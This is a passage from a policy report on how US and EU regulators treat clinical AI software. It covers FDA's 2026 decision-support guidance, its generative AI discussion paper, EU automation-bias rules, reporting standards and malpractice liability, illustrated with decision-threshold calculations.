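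The fourth criterion is the law's main protection against over-reliance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and which patients the data came from. It also recommends that the software alert the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

The criterion depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do. It does not require developers to test whether doctors review the basis for a recommendation, or whether they do it well. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. Physicians who checked CORA's citations often gave up a correct answer because they thought the citations supported a wrong one.

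### The guidance of January 2026

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about the third criterion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that software failed this criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation, or supported urgent decisions. FDA was concerned that highly automated software and time pressure would make doctors more prone to automation bias.

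FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Software that gives a single specific recommendation still fails the third criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute, so the software is still legally a device.

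Law firms disagree about whether FDA removed its discussion of automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that FDA removed its discussion of both automation bias and time pressure, and concludes that more software can now avoid device status. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says FDA moved the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion.

The reissued guidance supports Cooley's reading. FDA removed time pressure from the third criterion, but under the fourth it still considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It also still warns that automation bias increases when doctors have too little time to consider other information. Software must meet all four criteria to fall outside the definition of a device, so a tool for urgent decisions remains a device. The two factors now have a smaller formal role, but practice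 changes much less than JD Supra's account suggests.

FDA's examples show where it draws the line.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
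| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

Faruq and Deoras's examples of devices also include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert staff. Software like Epic's sepsis models appears to fit that description.

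Showing a single recommendation can be reasonable when a patient has only one suitable treatment, because adding two poor ones would not help the doctor. But Covington points out that FDA does not define how a developer should decide that a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. One of FDA's examples is a program that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Suppose a program does this for 1,000 patients because it puts the combined probability of all the alternatives below 2% for each patient. If it is well calibrated, fewer than 20 of those patients should have something else. If it is overconfident and the real figure is 10%, about 100 will have something else, and their doctors will see no alternative on the screen.

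The cardiovascular program could have the same problem with statins as QRISK3, and a doctor could easily miss it even after reviewing the inputs and validation results.

The FDA also relaxed its disclosure guidance for developers. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, a summary of the general approach now needs only enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. A shorter summary may be more useful, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read a long technical description, but it gives outside researchers less to check.

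### Testing software like a clinician

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

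The FDA suggests scoring risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes several of the FDA's examples.

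| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Software acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the score of software that pushes a patient towards an action. The FDA would also count unnecessary escalation as a harm, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to an emergency department.

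This is a reasonable way to decide how much evidence to ask for. It resembles the action threshold, in which the harm of acting on a false prediction determines how probable the prediction has to be. But the scale for independence may understate the risk from advice, because a doctor who nearly always accepts a recommendation gives the patient little more protection than software acting alone. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted half of the incorrect advice.

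Users can ask generative AI almost anything, so nobody can test every input. FDA's alternative is loosely based on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. The developer would first test the finished device on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or cases. FDA lists ten elements for these tests, including whether the software recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use, flags uncertain answers, gets doses right, and performs equally well for patients with different accents or levels of literacy.

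The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which FDA lists five methods in order of increasing rigour:

1. running the device on records of real patients;
2. shadow deployment, which is silent evaluation under another name;
3. consultations with actors playing patients;
4. having clinicians judge how the device handled real cases;
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

FDA does not expect every device to need the fifth.

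Benchmarking software is only partly comparable to licensing a doctor, because the doctor will make the decisions, while the software will advise someone else who makes them. A benchmark would not have shown that physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Clinicians' ratings can also improve without a measurable change in patients' health, as happened at Penda's clinics.

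The FDA also asks what should happen when the company behind a language model changes it without the device maker's involvement. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to announce updates. This would help with problems like GPT-4's changing advice on chest pain, but a company that sells a general-purpose model may see little reason to disclose its weaknesses voluntarily.

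According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), developers still cannot tell from FDA's paper whether a particular function is a device, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the paper's two scales relate to FDA's existing device classes. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance took several more years.

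### Evidence before or after sale

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. The developer could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and check for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study done before sale tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that no one predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier entry to the market, but its point about versions is sound. For example, the program tested in the MASAI trial already had a successor when the trial's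 final results came out.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. The FDA has suggested that data collected after a product goes on sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

The rule for using a tool during validation, *q* > *D* / (*D* + *G*), helps explain the dispute. If the yearly damage *D* from a harmful tool would equal the yearly good *G* from a helpful one, the probability *q* that the tool does good has to be above 50%. Now suppose monitoring would expose a harmful tool after three months and the hospital would then switch it off. The damage falls to a quarter, and the threshold becomes

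0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%

Good monitoring can therefore justify much earlier use, but only if it detects harm to patients, and none of the three methods necessarily does. Repeating a benchmark tests the software without its users. People reviewing outputs might approve good advice that clinicians ignore, or might not discover that patients did worse after following advice that looked sensible. If the hospital would not find out that the tool was harmful, *D* and the 50% threshold stay the same.

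Counting outcomes also takes many patients. Suppose a tool raises the rate of serious harm from 1% to 1.5%. Even a health system that knew the old rate exactly would need about 3,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and by then the tool would have seriously harmed about 18 more people than expected at the old rate. A widely sold tool could reach that many patients in days, but hospitals would have to pool their records to detect the rise. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan validation appeared, which gives little reason to rely on someone checking a tool after adoption.

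FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports scoring risk on two scales but warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay useful tools or discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). According to Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI and opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in an opaque system.

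AdvaMed's position shows a risk in the proposed exchange. If FDA required less evidence before sale and companies then succeeded in limiting the monitoring, patients would have less protection at both stages. This risk would be smaller if the authorisation expired unless the developer delivered the promised results.

In mid-November, FDA was still considering whether it needed a new framework. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft law, the PATIENT AI Act, which is open for comment until 1 December. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would divide AI products between FDA and the federal office for health information technology, and let FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Faster review of updates would help hospitals avoid outdated models, but a rolling review would still need a rule for when an update changes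 a model enough to require new clinical evidence.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable these people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

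FDA's passage on automation bias, by contrast, is in non-binding guidance. But making doctors aware of this bias may not achieve much, since planted errors in the Pakistani trial misled even physicians trained in AI. A developer could meet a duty to make doctors aware by adding a page to the manual. Testing whether doctors catch some deliberately wrong outputs would be a much better way to show that oversight works.

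The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new start dates.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is part of a regulated product, including medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
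| AI for uses listed separately in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

For most medical AI devices, the relevant date is therefore 2 August 2028. Until then, medical software has to meet the EU's existing device rules, which generally require an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A program that lists treatment options for doctors could be exempt in the United States but still need a certificate in Europe.

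### What reporting standards ask for

Regulators and doctors cannot judge a study if the paper leaves out its methods. Medical journals therefore use reporting standards, which are checklists of what a paper should contain. Three of these standards cover different stages of work on medical AI.

| Standard | Type of study | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or testing a prediction model | Where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, how they measured performance, including calibration, and enough detail for others to use the model |
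| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use by clinicians in real care | How users learned the system, how often they agreed with it and why they did not, what errors occurred, and what changed during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The version of the software, how staff selected and entered the data, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of errors |

TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items and applies to ordinary regression as well as machine learning. Its item on defining the outcome would have been useful for Epic's first sepsis model, which the company developed using billing codes. DECIDE-AI covers the stage at which Penda found that alerts sent when patients left for the pharmacy came too late. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for trials, including one on the version of the AI system. That item is relevant to the Kenyan trial, whose report names a release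 of GPT-4o that came out after the trial began.

Reporting standards do not require anyone to do a study. A developer who tests a model only on held-out patients from one hospital can complete every item of TRIPOD+AI, and careful readers will then see that the model was not externally validated. CONSORT-AI applies only if someone runs a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for very few authorised devices, so for most of the others there may be no trial to report.

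The Institute of Medicine's 2012 recommendations went further by setting out how a gene-expression test should be evaluated before it is used to direct patients' care. Reporting standards could have a similar effect if regulators and hospitals used them when deciding what to authorise or buy. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a tool without a study of its early clinical use, and ask for a report that follows DECIDE-AI. This would give developers a commercial reason to do the study.

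### When juries know what the AI said

Doctors also have to consider what might happen in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study published in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. They gave mock jurors simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage from a bleed in one case and died of lung cancer in the other. The researchers varied whether an AI had flagged the abnormality or also missed it.

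When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both figures were lower when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Bettelheim does not give the other percentages, which would be needed to tell how large these effects were.

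The error rate matters because jurors see the case in hindsight. They know that the patient had a bleed and that the AI was right, whereas the radiologist saw a flag that might have been one of many false ones. If only one flag in ten is correct, a radiologist who overrules a flag will usually be right, but patients whose flags were false have no reason to sue.

This could push doctors towards following flags that they should reject. Let *L* be the extra legal cost to the doctor of overruling a flag that turns out to be correct, measured in the same units as the benefit *B* and harm *H* to the patient. A doctor who takes this cost into account will follow the flag when

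*p*(*B* + *L*) > (1 − *p*)*H*

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B* + *L*)

If *H* is 1 and *B* is 9, the threshold is 10% when only the patient's interests count. If *L* is 10, the doctor's threshold falls to 5%. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 patients who each have a 7% chance of disease. Following up all of them brings a benefit of 70 × 9 = 630 and a harm of 930, so the patients as a group lose 300 units. But the doctor also avoids a legal cost of 70 × 10 = 700, which gives the doctor a reason to order every scan. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

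A doctor can also get into legal trouble by following bad advice. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, describes this as a bind in a paper discussed in Phillips's *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (2026). If following an incorrect flag also carried a legal cost of 10, the threshold in the example would be (1 + 10)/(1 + 9 + 10 + 10), or 37%. Doctors would then ignore many flags they should follow. Legal risk can therefore push doctors towards following flags or ignoring them, depending on the decision. An unnecessary scan rarely leads to a lawsuit, whereas an unnecessary operation easily could.

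Liability probably encourages over-reliance when AI flags a possible disease and the next step is another test. The evidence is indirect, because Bernstein and colleagues measured the verdicts of mock jurors, not what radiologists do. Real juries also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses who can explain false alarms. Liability cannot be the main cause of over-reliance, since radiologists in the Cologne experiment followed wrong suggestions when no patient could sue them. Some legal pressure might help where doctors ignore good advice, as Penda's clinicians often did.

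### Who should pay for an AI error?

Current law and public opinion often place responsibility on the doctor. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who reported that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Phillips reports that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the main law on defective products, though the position is not entirely settled.

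In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. It wants vendors to be responsible instead, along with hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its recommendation.

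If the law protected only doctors who followed AI advice, accepting it would be legally safer even when they had good reason to doubt it. Also protecting doctors who declined the advice would remove that pressure, but it could weaken the incentive to check the advice. A better rule might protect doctors who recorded a reasonable ground for either decision, such as a finding on the scan or the tool's known error rate.

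Making vendors liable would give them a reason to measure and fix errors. It could also lead them to lower the threshold for an alert, because a missed cancer is more likely to lead to a claim than a false alarm is. Doctors would then have more alerts to check in the same time.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, though hospitals would have to provide the time. The AMA wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Doctors would then have a better basis for overruling an AI flag, and jurors in a malpractice case could see the error rates that made them less likely to blame the radiologist.
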